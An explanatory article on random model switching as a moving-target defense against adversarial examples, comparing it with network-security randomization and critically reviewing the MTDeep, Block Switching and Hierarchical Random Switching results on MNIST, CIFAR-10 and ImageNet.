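# Random model switching and moving-target defenses for neural classifiers

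## What is random model switching, and what did it borrow from network security?

Random model switching is a defense for machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort images, e-mails or files into classes. The defender trains several classifiers for the same task and picks one at random to answer each query. This is meant to make adversarial examples less effective. These are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. An attacker who prepares such an input cannot know which classifier will receive it. The defense is also called a randomized ensemble or a mixture of classifiers. Several papers present it as a form of moving-target defense, a family of network security methods that keep changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated.

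### Adversarial examples

A classifier $f$ assigns a class $f(x)$ to an input $x$, whose correct class is $y$. An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ with $f(x+\delta)\neq y$, where the perturbation $\delta$ is so small that a person would still see the same thing. Researchers define "small" with a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which allows the attacker to use any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$. The norm is often the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common budget for small color photographs is 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial examples also affect deployed systems. Small stickers on the road misled the lane detector of Tesla's Autopilot and could send the car into the opposite lane, as Song, Yan and Tan recount in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019).

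Most attacks follow a gradient. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y))\big).$$

Here $L$ uses the network's class scores, $\eta$ is the step size, and the sign keeps only the direction of change for each pixel. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the result back to the nearest valid input within the budget around the original $x$. An attack that ends without a misclassification proves little, since a better search might have found one.

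Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under the worst allowed perturbation, and adversarial risk is one minus that share. Nobody can try every perturbation, so experiments usually report accuracy under a particular attack, which can overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it. Gradient masking makes the overestimate large. The defense leaves the gradients flat, noisy or otherwise unhelpful, so PGD fails even though the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker could find them with a different search. Adversarial training is a more direct defense, in which the defender runs an attack against the model during training and trains the model on the results with their correct labels.

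Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A black-box attacker sees only its answers to queries. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals. For a pool, that means knowing every classifier and the probability that the defender draws each one, but not which one the defender will draw next. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. Song and colleagues point out that most defenses against adversarial examples break this rule and fail once an attacker learns how they work.

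Attackers often don't need the exact model, because adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that a perturbation made against one model may also fool another the attacker has never seen. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute on the target's outputs, run PGD on the substitute and submit the result to the target. Transfer rates vary a great deal with the models and the attack. When Song and colleagues tested perturbations built against one base network on newly trained networks, between 7% and 17% still worked. Any defense that relies on having several models has to account for transfer.

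### One member per query

A pool consists of members $f_1,\dots,f_n$ with sampling probabilities $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ that sum to one. Member $i$ answers each query with probability $\alpha_i$, independently of the input and of earlier draws. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) gave essentially this definition for spam and malware filters in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, and presented it as the natural interpretation of moving-target defense for a learning system.

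For a pool, robust accuracy becomes an average over the draw:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}[f_i(x+\delta)=y]\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the member is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is outside the sum because the attacker has to choose a single perturbation before the draw and use it against whichever member is drawn.

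Suppose a pool has two members, each equally likely to be drawn, and both classify an input correctly. One allowed perturbation fools only the first member, another fools only the second, and none fools both. Either member used alone would fail every time against an attacker who knows it, while the pool fails half the time. Such an input is called a matching-pennies input, after the children's game in which one player tries to guess which side of a coin the other is showing. If some allowed perturbation instead fools both members, the attacker uses it and the pool fails every time, so random switching doesn't help. The case for random switching therefore depends on how many inputs are matching-pennies inputs.

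A voting ensemble runs all of the same models on every query and combines their outputs by vote or average, so the same input always gets the same answer. To an attacker, the ensemble is one large fixed classifier, and a white-box attacker can run PGD on it. Voting requires $n$ model evaluations per query, while random switching requires one, though the defender still has to store all $n$ models. On clean inputs, voting is often more accurate than the individual members because their errors partly cancel. Random switching's clean accuracy is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so adding a weak member lowers it.

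### Moving targets in networks

Security researchers had worked on moving-target defenses for years. In a conventional network, addresses, software versions and memory layouts stay the same, so an intruder can study them and use the findings later. Moving-target defenses try to remove this advantage by changing parts of the system. Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, sorted these defenses by what they change: the network, the platform a program runs on, its runtime environment, the software itself, or the format of the data. An earlier survey from the group had counted more than 120 academic papers on the subject.

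Changing network addresses is the easiest example to picture. One scheme modifies the server that assigns addresses so that each machine keeps its address only briefly, which makes a worm's prepared list of victims out of date. *Chhoyhopper* (Rizvi and Heidemann, 2021) applies the idea to remote logins over SSH. The service hops between addresses in the enormous IPv6 address space, and a client has to work out the current address before it can connect.

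The moving-target defense most similar to model switching changes the platform. Okhravi and colleagues describe a system that keeps a pool of virtual web servers with different software, such as Microsoft's web server on Windows and Apache on Red Hat Linux, and assigns each incoming request to one of them at random. Random model switching does almost the same thing with classifiers instead of servers.

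Address space layout randomization (ASLR) is a moving-target defense that has clearly proved useful. It puts a program's code and data at random locations in memory, so an exploit that needs a fixed address fails. All major desktop operating systems now include it. But Okhravi and colleagues found that most proposed moving-target defenses existed only in academic papers. In *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, Hamlet and Lamb (2016) could name only a small number of widely adopted defenses, chiefly ASLR, after more than ten years of research.

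There are also good theoretical reasons for caution. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, compares re-randomizing a system repeatedly with randomizing it once. Against an attacker who guesses the secret key, re-randomizing helps by at most a factor of two, because the attacker can no longer rule out keys that have failed. It doesn't help at all against an exploit that never depended on the key. They saw the most promise against attackers who learn the key piece by piece. In their example, an attacker can test a four-byte key one byte at a time, which takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes if the key stays fixed. If the key changes after every four probes, the attacker must guess all 32 bits at once. If it changes after every 100 probes, the chance of success per round is about 0.09% on their assumptions, so a quarter of a million probes are enough for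 a 90% chance of getting in. They judged the slower schedule ineffective. That seems right for a busy server, though the attacker still needs far more probes than with a fixed key.

Recent measurements also suggest that attacks succeed less often when the defense changes faster. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) randomized the paths that traffic takes through a small emulated network with four switches and five hosts. It reports that attacks succeeded 4–20% of the time when paths changed every 10 seconds and 54–73% of the time when they changed every 30 seconds. I would rely on the direction of this effect more than on the exact percentages.

 

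The success rates match a formula in the paper, which assumes an attacker who needs three seconds to scan and five to exploit. At a 10-second interval, the attacker has usable information 20% of the time, and an intrusion with two hops succeeds 4% of the time. If the attacker needs only two seconds to scan and three to exploit, the 4% rises to 25%.

Movement can even make a system less secure. Okhravi and colleagues imagine a vulnerable program that migrates among several platforms. Migration multiplies the attacker's work if they have to control all the platforms, but it helps them if brief control of any one is enough, because they can find a flaw in one platform and wait for the program to move there. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell likewise found settings in their mathematical models at which the defense lowers the system's security.

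### Spam filters with a hidden draw

Researchers used random choices to hide classifiers from attackers before they borrowed the moving-target label. In 2008 Biggio, Fumera and Roli tried this on SpamAssassin in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*. SpamAssassin is an open-source filter that applies hundreds of small rules to an e-mail, adds up their scores and marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. Many spam filters and intrusion detectors were similarly made of modules, so a defender could randomize them just by changing the modules' weights.

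They trained 100 sets of weights, each on a different random sample of 1,000 e-mails, and assumed that the filter was equally likely to use any of them. Their simulated spammer knew all 100 sets and these odds. It could lower the score of any rule, for a penalty equal to the reduction, and did so whenever the expected gain from evasion exceeded the penalty. On 55,419 test messages, the filter missed 0.97% of the spam when the spammer changed nothing, 19.55% when the spammer knew which set was in use, and 11.21% when it did not. The false alarm rate was 0.69% in all three cases.

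That is a real gain, but it comes from a different setting. The filter's weights were drawn once and did not switch from message to message, and no actual e-mails were rewritten. More importantly, the model subtracts a penalty from the spammer's payoff for every change. Biggio and colleagues illustrate the effect with two equally likely filters and a spammer who gains 5 by getting through. Evading the lenient filter carries a penalty of 3, while evading the strict one carries a penalty of 6 and gets past both. A spammer who knows that the lenient filter is active accepts the penalty of 3 and has a net gain of 2. One who doesn't know which filter is active would expect to gain only 2.5 from the same changes, less than the penalty, and so gives up and gets caught.

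The benefit of switching randomly between the same two filters disappears under a perturbation budget, which lets the attacker make any change up to a set size without penalty. With a budget of 6, the attacker evades both filters every time. With a budget of 4, the attacker evades the random pair half the time, while the strict filter alone would have stopped every attempt, though it might also have raised more false alarms. Uncertainty does much less to deter this attacker than one who is penalized for each change.

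The explicit link to network security came a few years later, when Colbaugh and Glass (2013) applied the term "moving target defense" to machine learning in *Moving target defense for adaptive adversaries*. In *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013) described a method for spam and malware filters that divides the input features at random into subsets, trains one filter on each subset, and schedules which filter is active at any time. Rota Bulò, Pelillo and colleagues (2016) returned to randomization as a way to hide a spam or malware classifier from its attackers, and Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) applied moving-target defense to deep neural networks in *MTDeep*.

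### Where the analogy gives way

The analogy holds up very well for the timing of re-randomization. A network defender has to decide how often to re-randomize, because each change takes resources but an attacker may discover a key that stays in use too long. In random switching, the key is the identity of the member that answers the next query. It is drawn when the query arrives and used for one answer, and earlier draws carry no information about it. This is the fastest possible schedule by the standards of Evans and colleagues, and it adds almost no overhead.

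Random model switching changes only which model is drawn. The models themselves stay the same, and a white-box attacker has copies of them. A network intruder must scan and probe the live system, so rapid switching defeats an intruder whose preparation takes longer than the interval between changes. An attacker on classifiers can do this preparation offline, with as many PGD steps as they like, and what they learn stays valid when the defender draws again. The prepared perturbation then needs only a single query.

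A failed attack on a randomly switched classifier is also less likely to alert the defender. A wrong guess at a memory address usually crashes the server process, and Evans and colleagues suggest using such crashes as a signal to re-randomize. When a perturbation fails to fool the selected model, the model returns an ordinary, correct answer, which gives the defender no reason to suspect an attack. Song and colleagues make the same criticism of switching among a handful of models that the attacker knows, which they call a "weak form of MTD", because only one model is active at a time and there is no other answer to compare with its own. The attacker can often try again. If the models that a perturbation fools are selected a quarter of the time in total, eight independent tries give a 90% chance of at least one success.

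The secret is also small. With $n$ equally likely members in the pool, each draw hides $\log_2 n$ bits from the attacker, which is one bit for two members, two for four, and about 2.6 for six. An early Linux version of ASLR hid the location of shared libraries behind 16 bits on 32-bit machines, and Evans and colleagues cite an attack that broke it by brute force in 216 seconds on average. To offer even that much uncertainty, a pool would need 65,536 members, and no perturbation could work on more than one of them.

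In practice, one perturbation often fools several members. Exploit writers use a comparable trick called a NOP sled, a run of do-nothing instructions in front of the attack code. A jump that lands anywhere in the run reaches the code, so the attacker needn't know the exact address. A sled of 127 bytes removes up to seven bits of uncertainty about that address. Similarly, a perturbation that fools two of four equally likely members removes one of the two bits of uncertainty about which member will respond. An attacker can look for shared weaknesses directly with an averaged attack, which follows the gradient of the members' expected loss.

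Security engineers can sometimes design versions of a program so that they are guaranteed not to share a weakness. Evans and colleagues describe N-variant systems, which run several versions of a program on the same input and treat any difference in their behavior as a sign of attack. If one version uses only memory addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1, no injected absolute address is valid in both. There is no similar guarantee that two image classifiers trained for the same task won't share a weakness.

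The classifiers in a pool may be hard to keep different from one another, because the defender wants them all to be accurate. Vorobeychik and Li analyzed an attacker who observes the outputs of a two-member pool and fits a single classifier to them. The attacker's error is $\Delta\min(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of drawing the first member and $\Delta$ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Two classifiers that are each wrong on at most 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4%, so even with equal odds the attacker's copy mispredicts the pool's output at most 2% of the time. In their tests on the Enron e-mail collection, with each member trained on half of the features, randomization made copying harder, but the advantage faded as the training set grew and the members became more alike. However, $\Delta$ counts only disagreements on ordinary inputs. A switching defense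 can use only differences in which perturbations fool each network, and two networks can differ in this way even when they agree on nearly every clean photograph.

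## How can game theory set the odds of each model being picked?

A defender with a pool of classifiers has to decide how often to draw each one. Equal odds send as many queries to the most vulnerable member as to the most robust. MTDeep, the system that Sengupta and colleagues proposed in 2017, measures how each member performs against a list of known attacks, then calculates the odds that give the pool the highest accuracy against the worst attack on the list. The calculation is exact, but it guarantees that accuracy only against the listed attacks.

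### The players and their payoffs

MTDeep treats classification as a game between a defender, who owns the pool, and a user, who submits an image. The user may be legitimate or malicious, and the defender can't tell which. This makes it a Bayesian game, in which at least one player is unsure what type of opponent they face. A legitimate user can only submit an unaltered image. A malicious user picks an attack $u$ from a set $U$. Sengupta and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who can prepare an attack against each network in the pool.

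The payoffs are percentages. If the user is legitimate and the defender draws member $i$, the user and defender both receive $a_i$, the member's accuracy on clean images. If the user is malicious, the attacker receives the fooling rate $e_{i,u}$, the share of test images that member $i$ misclassifies under attack $u$, and the defender receives $100-e_{i,u}$. The defender's interests therefore match the legitimate user's and directly oppose the attacker's.

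The order of moves also matters, because the defender has to deploy the system first and an attacker who watches it for long enough can estimate its sampling probabilities. MTDeep assumes that the attacker has already done this and will respond with the most damaging attack. This makes the interaction a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding.

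The last ingredient is a weight $\lambda$, the probability that a given input comes from an attacker. The defender chooses sampling probabilities $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ to solve

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \Big[\lambda\,\min_{u\in U}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,(100-e_{i,u})+(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,a_i\Big].$$

The first sum is the pool's expected accuracy under attack $u$, and the minimum selects the attack that lowers it most. The second sum is the pool's accuracy on clean images. At $\lambda=0$ the solution is to use the most accurate network every time, while at $\lambda=1$ only accuracy under attack counts. The right value depends on the application. In a doctoral thesis that extends the work, *The What, When, and How of Strategic Movement in Adversarial Settings*, Sengupta (2020) suggests weighting attacks heavily for a bank that reads handwritten amounts on checks, and very lightly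 for a service that captions photos for visually impaired people.

Sengupta and colleagues solve the problem with a mixed-integer quadratic program, which also handles games where the attacker's gains and the defender's losses differ. In this game the gains and losses are equal and the legitimate user has no choices to make, so an ordinary linear program finds the same odds. The attacker does not need to randomize, because once the odds are known, some single attack does at least as well as any mixture.

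A small example from the slides of Sengupta and colleagues shows how to set the odds. Network 1 classifies 20% of images correctly under the attack aimed at it and 40% under the attack aimed at network 2. Network 2 classifies 45% correctly under the attack on network 1 and 10% under the attack aimed at it. If the defender picks network 1 with probability $p$, the pool's accuracy is $45-25p$ under the attack on network 1 and $10+30p$ under the attack on network 2. Raising $p$ lowers the first accuracy and raises the second, so the worst-case accuracy is highest where the two are equal, at $p=7/11$, or about 64%. The pool then gets 29% under either attack. The worst-case accuracy would be 20% for the better network alone and 25% with equal odds.

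### The MNIST game

Sengupta and colleagues first tested MTDeep on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained three networks: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects local patterns across the image; a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no built-in information about which pixels are near each other; and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN), which processes the image as a sequence. Their accuracies on clean images were 99.1%, 98.3% and 98.7%, respectively.

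Sengupta and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is essentially PGD with a single large step. The budget was 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They made one set of adversarial images against each of the three networks and tested every network on all three sets. The first three rows of the table give the accuracies in percent, and the last two are calculated by averaging them.

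| Defender uses | Attack on the CNN | Attack on the MLP | Attack on the HRNN | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN only | 11.63 | 47.54 | 74.65 | 11.63 |
| MLP only | 36.37 | 1.96 | 38.10 | 1.96 |
| HRNN only | 35.72 | 24.08 | 9.65 | 9.65 |
| Uniform odds | 27.91 | 24.53 | 40.80 | 24.53 |
| MTDeep's odds | 29.16 | 29.16 | 29.20 | 29.16 |

With $\lambda=1$, MTDeep draws the CNN with probability 0.274, the MLP with probability 0.061 and the HRNN with probability 0.665. Under the attack on the CNN, the pool's accuracy is

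$$0.274\times 11.63+0.061\times 36.37+0.665\times 35.72\approx 29.16.$$

The other two columns give almost the same number, so the attacker gains almost nothing by choosing one attack over another. Under uniform odds, the attacker would choose the attack on the MLP and reduce the pool's accuracy to 24.5%. The best single network, the CNN, gets 11.6%.

The HRNN gets two thirds of the queries, even though the CNN has the better worst case, because the attack on the CNN also does a lot of damage to the other networks, while the attack on the HRNN leaves the CNN with almost 75% accuracy. A modest share of CNN draws is therefore enough to protect the pool from the attack on the HRNN. Moving another ten percentage points from the HRNN to the CNN would lower the pool's accuracy under the attack on the CNN to about 26.7%, and the attacker would switch to that attack.

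The MLP adds only half a percentage point, since a pool of just the CNN and the HRNN, with the odds recalculated, would still get 28.7%. Including the MLP also barely lowers clean accuracy, because all three networks are about equally good on unaltered digits. MTDeep's odds give 98.8% on those digits, 0.3 points below the CNN.

These small differences on clean images also make the exact value of $\lambda$ unimportant. With the same payoffs, the defender should start mixing once attacks make up more than about 1.6% of inputs. Above about 6%, the best odds are the same as if every input were an attack. A defender who doesn't know whether the true share is 10% or 90% can therefore use the same odds.

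An accuracy of 29% is poor for a task with ten classes, where random guessing gets about 10%. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and present MTDeep as an addition to other defenses. A later version of the experiment, reported in the thesis, used nine attacks, made by running FGSM, PGD and DeepFool against each of the three networks. DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary between classes and pushes the image across it. Each network fell to 0% accuracy under at least one attack, while MTDeep kept about 24% and switching with uniform odds kept about 20%. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching itself, and the game-theoretic odds added about four points.

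### Six networks on ImageNet

The larger test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and six networks that other researchers had trained. Computing a separate perturbation for every photograph would have taken too long, so Sengupta and colleagues used universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern, made for a particular network, that causes errors when an attacker adds it to almost any photograph. The patterns changed each pixel value by no more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

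At $\lambda=1$, MTDeep's accuracy was 42% under the worst of the six patterns. Most of the single networks got about 20% in their worst case, and the best, VGG-19, got 22.2%, about 20 points below MTDeep. According to the same payoff table, uniform odds would have given 35.4%. Random guessing would get 0.1%.

MTDeep's odds were 0.171 for CaffeNet, 0.241 for GoogLeNet, 0.401 for VGG-19 and 0.187 for ResNet-152. It never picked VGG-F or VGG-16, and the payoffs suggest this is because each shared most of its weakness with a network that stayed. The pattern made for VGG-19 also brings VGG-16 down to 26.9%, and the pattern made for CaffeNet brings VGG-F down to 28.2%. The six networks were therefore closer to four distinct targets. Sengupta and colleagues likewise found that the benefit leveled off as they added networks.

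This time the defense noticeably reduced accuracy on clean photographs. The odds that work best under attack give 91.7%, compared with 95.5% for ResNet-152 alone, mainly because CaffeNet gets only 83.6%. The 42% figure probably also overstates the defense's robustness. A universal perturbation has to work on every photograph, so an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each photograph can exploit weaknesses that a fixed pattern misses.

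### Switching among adversarially trained networks

MTDeep only sets the odds of picking each network, so a defender can strengthen the networks first. Sengupta and colleagues trained the three MNIST networks on FGSM images, then attacked them with FGSM and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower method that searches for a very small perturbation that still causes a misclassification. The CNN was now the most robust network, with 80% accuracy in its worst case.

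The 2017 paper puts MTDeep's error rate at about 24% in this test, compared with 20% for the CNN. That can't be right for optimal odds, because MTDeep could match the CNN by drawing it every time. According to the paper's payoff table, drawing the CNN about 60% of the time and the MLP about 40% gives a 16% error rate. Uniform odds give 23%, so the reported figure almost certainly describes uniform choice. The slides of Sengupta and colleagues support this reading, since they show MTDeep gaining four points over adversarial training alone and uniform choice doing worse than the CNN.

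Even the corrected gain is uncertain, because Sengupta and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on only 20 images. Each image is worth five percentage points, more than the advantage over the CNN. The comparison does show convincingly that uniform switching can be harmful, since it makes the defender use the HRNN a third of the time, even though that network is only 60% accurate under the attack.

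The later experiments replaced this test with a larger one, in which Sengupta trained the MNIST networks with ensemble adversarial training. This method teaches each network to resist perturbations made against itself and against other networks. The training used only FGSM images, and DeepFool and PGD still reduced the best single network's worst-case accuracy to 4.41%, compared with 54.71% for MTDeep.

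This is by far the largest gain in the MTDeep experiments, and it came from attacks transferring less between networks. The PGD attack on the MLP cut that network's accuracy to 0%, but the CNN still got 72% and the HRNN 82%. Sengupta could not explain why the training had made the attacks so specific to one network. The game-theoretic odds again contributed little, since picking each network with equal probability gives about 51% under the same payoffs. The 4.41% baseline is also low, and it comes from networks trained only against a one-step attack, so the result is weak evidence of what switching would add to networks trained against PGD.

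### Differential immunity

All these results depend on how much one attack damages several members. Sengupta and colleagues summarize this in a number they call differential immunity:

$$\delta=\min_{u\in U}\frac{\max_i e_{i,u}-\min_i e_{i,u}+1}{\max_i e_{i,u}+1}.$$

The score addresses a question that Sengupta and colleagues posed in slides for a 2019 talk: "Can one attack kill all?" For each attack, the numerator measures the gap between how often it fools the most vulnerable member and how often it fools the least vulnerable one. The denominator lowers the score of attacks that are very effective against at least one member. Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator prevents division by zero and keeps the score above zero when an attack fools every member equally often. The pool's score is the lowest score of any attack.

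In the first MNIST game, the attack on the CNN determines the score $\delta$. It fools the CNN 88.37% of the time and the MLP, the most resistant network, 63.63% of the time, so $\delta=(88.37-63.63+1)/(88.37+1)\approx 0.29$. Sengupta and colleagues report 0.34 for ImageNet, but their printed payoffs give 0.40 under the same formula. Both scores are low, even though the networks have very different designs.

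Sengupta reports the later experiments for $\lambda=1$, and their results can be compared across four pools. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

| Pool | Differential immunity | Best single network | MTDeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 | 3% | 24.8% |
| MNIST | 0.19 | 0% | 23.68% |
| ImageNet | 0.34 | 22.2% | 42.88% |
| MNIST, ensemble adversarial training | 0.78 | 4.41% | 54.71% |

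The evidence is thin for the general trend Sengupta sees toward larger gains at higher immunity. The pool with by far the highest immunity score has by far the largest gain, but the other three gain between 20.7 and 23.7 points, and their gains don't follow the order of their scores. Sengupta argues that the ImageNet gain deserves more credit because the task has so many classes, which is reasonable but doesn't establish a trend.

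The formula also ignores every member between the most and least vulnerable. Suppose one attack on a three-member pool always fools two members and never fools the third, while another always fools one and never fools the other two. Both get the maximum $\delta$ of 1, but with uniform odds the pool's accuracy is 33% under the first attack and 67% under the second. The full payoff table is therefore a better guide than $\delta$, and the defender needs it anyway to calculate the odds.

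### An attack that is missing from the table

Every attack in the MNIST and ImageNet games targets one network, and any damage to the others is a side effect. An attacker who knows the whole pool has no reason to target only one network and can instead use an averaged attack on all of them.

Suppose such an attack fools each of the three original MNIST networks 85% of the time. This adds a fourth column to the payoff table, with an accuracy of 15% in every row. For any odds the defender might choose,

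$$15\,\alpha_{\text{CNN}}+15\,\alpha_{\text{MLP}}+15\,\alpha_{\text{HRNN}}=15,$$

because the probabilities sum to one. No choice of odds can raise the pool's guaranteed accuracy above 15%. MTDeep's advantage over the CNN alone would shrink from 17.5 points to 3.4, and differential immunity would fall from 0.29 to about 0.01. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any table: the pool can't do better against an attack than the member that resists it best.

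The 85% is hypothetical, but measured attacks come close to this pattern. In Sengupta's later MNIST tests, the FGSM attack on the CNN used no information about the MLP or the HRNN, yet it fooled all three networks on 4,788 of 10,000 images, so changing the odds of picking each network could not prevent those errors.

The same tests show that the best attack on one network may be a poor attack on the pool. PGD cut the CNN's accuracy to 0%, while FGSM left it at 10.28%. But PGD's images transferred badly to the other networks, and MTDeep would classify about 44% of them correctly, compared with 24% of the FGSM images. So adding stronger attacks on individual networks doesn't necessarily make the test harder for a pool.

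Even with no new attacks, MTDeep's figures can also overstate its robust accuracy because they are averaged over images. In the game, the attacker must use one attack for the whole test set, whereas a real attacker can choose a different attack for each image. Suppose one attack fools every member on half of the images and none on the other half, and a second attack does the reverse. The pool would have 50% accuracy against each attack, but an attacker who picked the right one for each image would reduce the pool's accuracy to zero.

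When a new attack appears, the defender can add it to the table and recalculate the odds. Sengupta tried this with a black-box attack built on a substitute network. The pool got about 32% accuracy against it, better than the 24% it got against the worst attack already listed, so the odds stayed the same. Until the defender makes such an update, though, the pool may be less secure than its best member. In the original MNIST game, an unlisted attack that cut the CNN's accuracy to 12% and the other two networks' to 5% would cut MTDeep's pool to 6.9%, below the CNN's worst case of 11.6%. If the new attack works equally well on every member, recalculating the odds doesn't help, so the defender has to change the networks themselves.

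Other switching defenses face the same limit. Roy, Chhabra and colleagues (2019), in *A Moving Target Defense against Adversarial Machine Learning*, also design their defense for a rational attacker. They report reasonable accuracy even when attacks require no resources and can reduce accuracy to zero, which is possible only if no available attack does that to every model at once. *HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) combines moving-target defense with a majority vote so that models that resist an attack can compensate for those that don't, but the vote can't help when an attack fools every model.

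## How do later systems build, renew and switch their pools?

MTDeep takes a few existing networks and only sets the odds of drawing each one. Most later systems change the pool itself instead of calculating odds. Some train more members or switch parts of a network, while others make new members on the user's device or discard the whole pool after a fixed number of queries. Their reported accuracies under attack range from under 40% to about 98%, but the attackers in these tests knew very different amounts about the pool.

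### Drawing whole networks

The simplest pool contains copies of one network design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, built pools of 10, 20 and 50 such networks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. A random member answers each query. The attacker has full access to one member, also chosen at random, and prepares perturbations against it. In a pool of $n$ members, the defender draws that same member with probability $1/n$.

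Their main attack was a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which perturbs an image to make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. They varied the margin by which that class had to outscore the others in the known network. A larger margin needs a larger perturbation, which also transfers better to other networks. On CIFAR-10, the known network's accuracy fell to about 0% at every margin. A pool of ten kept 81.6% accuracy at the smallest margin and 58.9% at the largest, compared with about 84% for a single network on clean photographs. On traffic signs, the pool kept 73.5% and 41.7%.

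Some of these averages depend heavily on luck. On MNIST at the smallest margin, the pool of 20 got 84.5% and the pool of 10 got 96.4%, even though the larger pool should be harder to attack. The larger pool's standard deviation over ten runs was 28 points. These results are consistent with the defender drawing one member per run, not one per image, and drawing the attacker's member in one of the ten runs. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of their other low results to such matches. The 81.6% on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of only one point, so the defender probably never drew the known network. Accounting for the one-in-ten chance of a match, the expected accuracy would be about $0.9\times 81.6\approx 73\%$.

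Training 50 networks takes a lot of computation, so they also tried a method that needs less. It adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights of one trained network, which can produce a new member for every query. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, this lowered accuracy only from 84.0% to 83.3%. The noisy copy classified 69.7% of the attacked photographs correctly at the smallest margin, but only 8.9% at the next. The copies are so similar to the original that a slightly stronger perturbation fools them too, so adding noise is not enough for a defender who makes members from a base network.

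Zhou and colleagues also gave the attacker more knowledge, though the attacker still knew only a tenth of the pool. They trained 100 networks, attacked a voting ensemble of ten, and used the vote of another ten drawn at random as the defense. This worked well at the smallest margin but much less well at larger ones, where a single random member did better than the vote. They argue that if attackers train their own ensemble, the defender can train a new set of ensembles on similar data and keep most of them secret. That helps only if perturbations made on the attacker's ensemble fail on the defender's, and their test suggests that strong ones often succeed.

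*MULDEF* (2018) also draws a whole model for each input, from a family of up to five that it builds from the model it protects. It aims for "robustness diversity", meaning that an adversarial example that fools one model should fail on the others. The paper reports that accuracy on adversarial examples rose by 22–74% in a white-box scenario, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed similar. This definition of diversity, like MTDeep's list of attacks, does not cover perturbations made against all the models at once.

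### Switching parts of a network

A network processes an image in layers, so a defender can keep several versions of some layers and switch among them. In *Block Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first train five complete networks separately. They keep the lower layers of each network as five parallel channels, discard the upper layers, and put one new set of upper layers on top of all five channels. For each query, the system picks a channel at random and passes the image through it and then through the shared upper layers.

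The new upper layers start with random weights, and the five channels encode images in different ways, so the system needs a second round of training. Each step activates one random channel and updates it along with the shared layers. This took only one pass over the training images for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10. Switching has little effect on accuracy because each channel works on its own and the upper layers have been trained to use the output of all of them. On CIFAR-10 the switching network was 78.7% accurate, compared with an average of 79.0% for the five original networks.

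The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only 22.2% of the time against a switching network with five channels and 12.1% against one with nine. The attacker ran it on the switching network itself, so each gradient came from whichever channel was active at that step. Wang and colleagues report no test in which the attacker averaged gradients over the channels. They counted an attack as successful only if the network assigned the image to the attacker's chosen class, so if the attacker wanted a dog classified as a ship and the network called it a cat, the defense was counted as successful. The five-channel network may therefore have misclassified more than 22.2% of the images.

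The same group's second system, Hierarchical Random Switching, puts several switching blocks in a row. It picks a channel in each block, and the chosen channels form a path through the network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* that every path has the same structure as the original network. Two blocks of 30 channels each give 900 paths, although the defender stores only 60 channels. Many of these paths share a channel in the first block and differ only after it.

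Training all 900 paths separately would take far too long, so the group trains the blocks from the bottom up:

1. They train 30 complete networks from random weights, keep the lower part of each as a channel of the first block, and freeze those weights.
2. For each channel of the second block, they start with new random weights and train while the first block keeps switching. The new channel thus learns to work with all 30 lower channels.
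3. If there are more blocks, they freeze the second block and continue upward in the same way.

This takes 60 training runs instead of 900. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs fell by only half a point, from 79.2% to 78.7%.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, PGD made the defense classify 51.1% of images as the attacker's chosen class. CW-PGD, a version that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, did so for 54.5%. Both attacks succeeded every time against three other randomized defenses, which drop neurons or add noise. Adversarial training that stopped as many attacks lost about seven percentage points more accuracy on clean images than this defense did.

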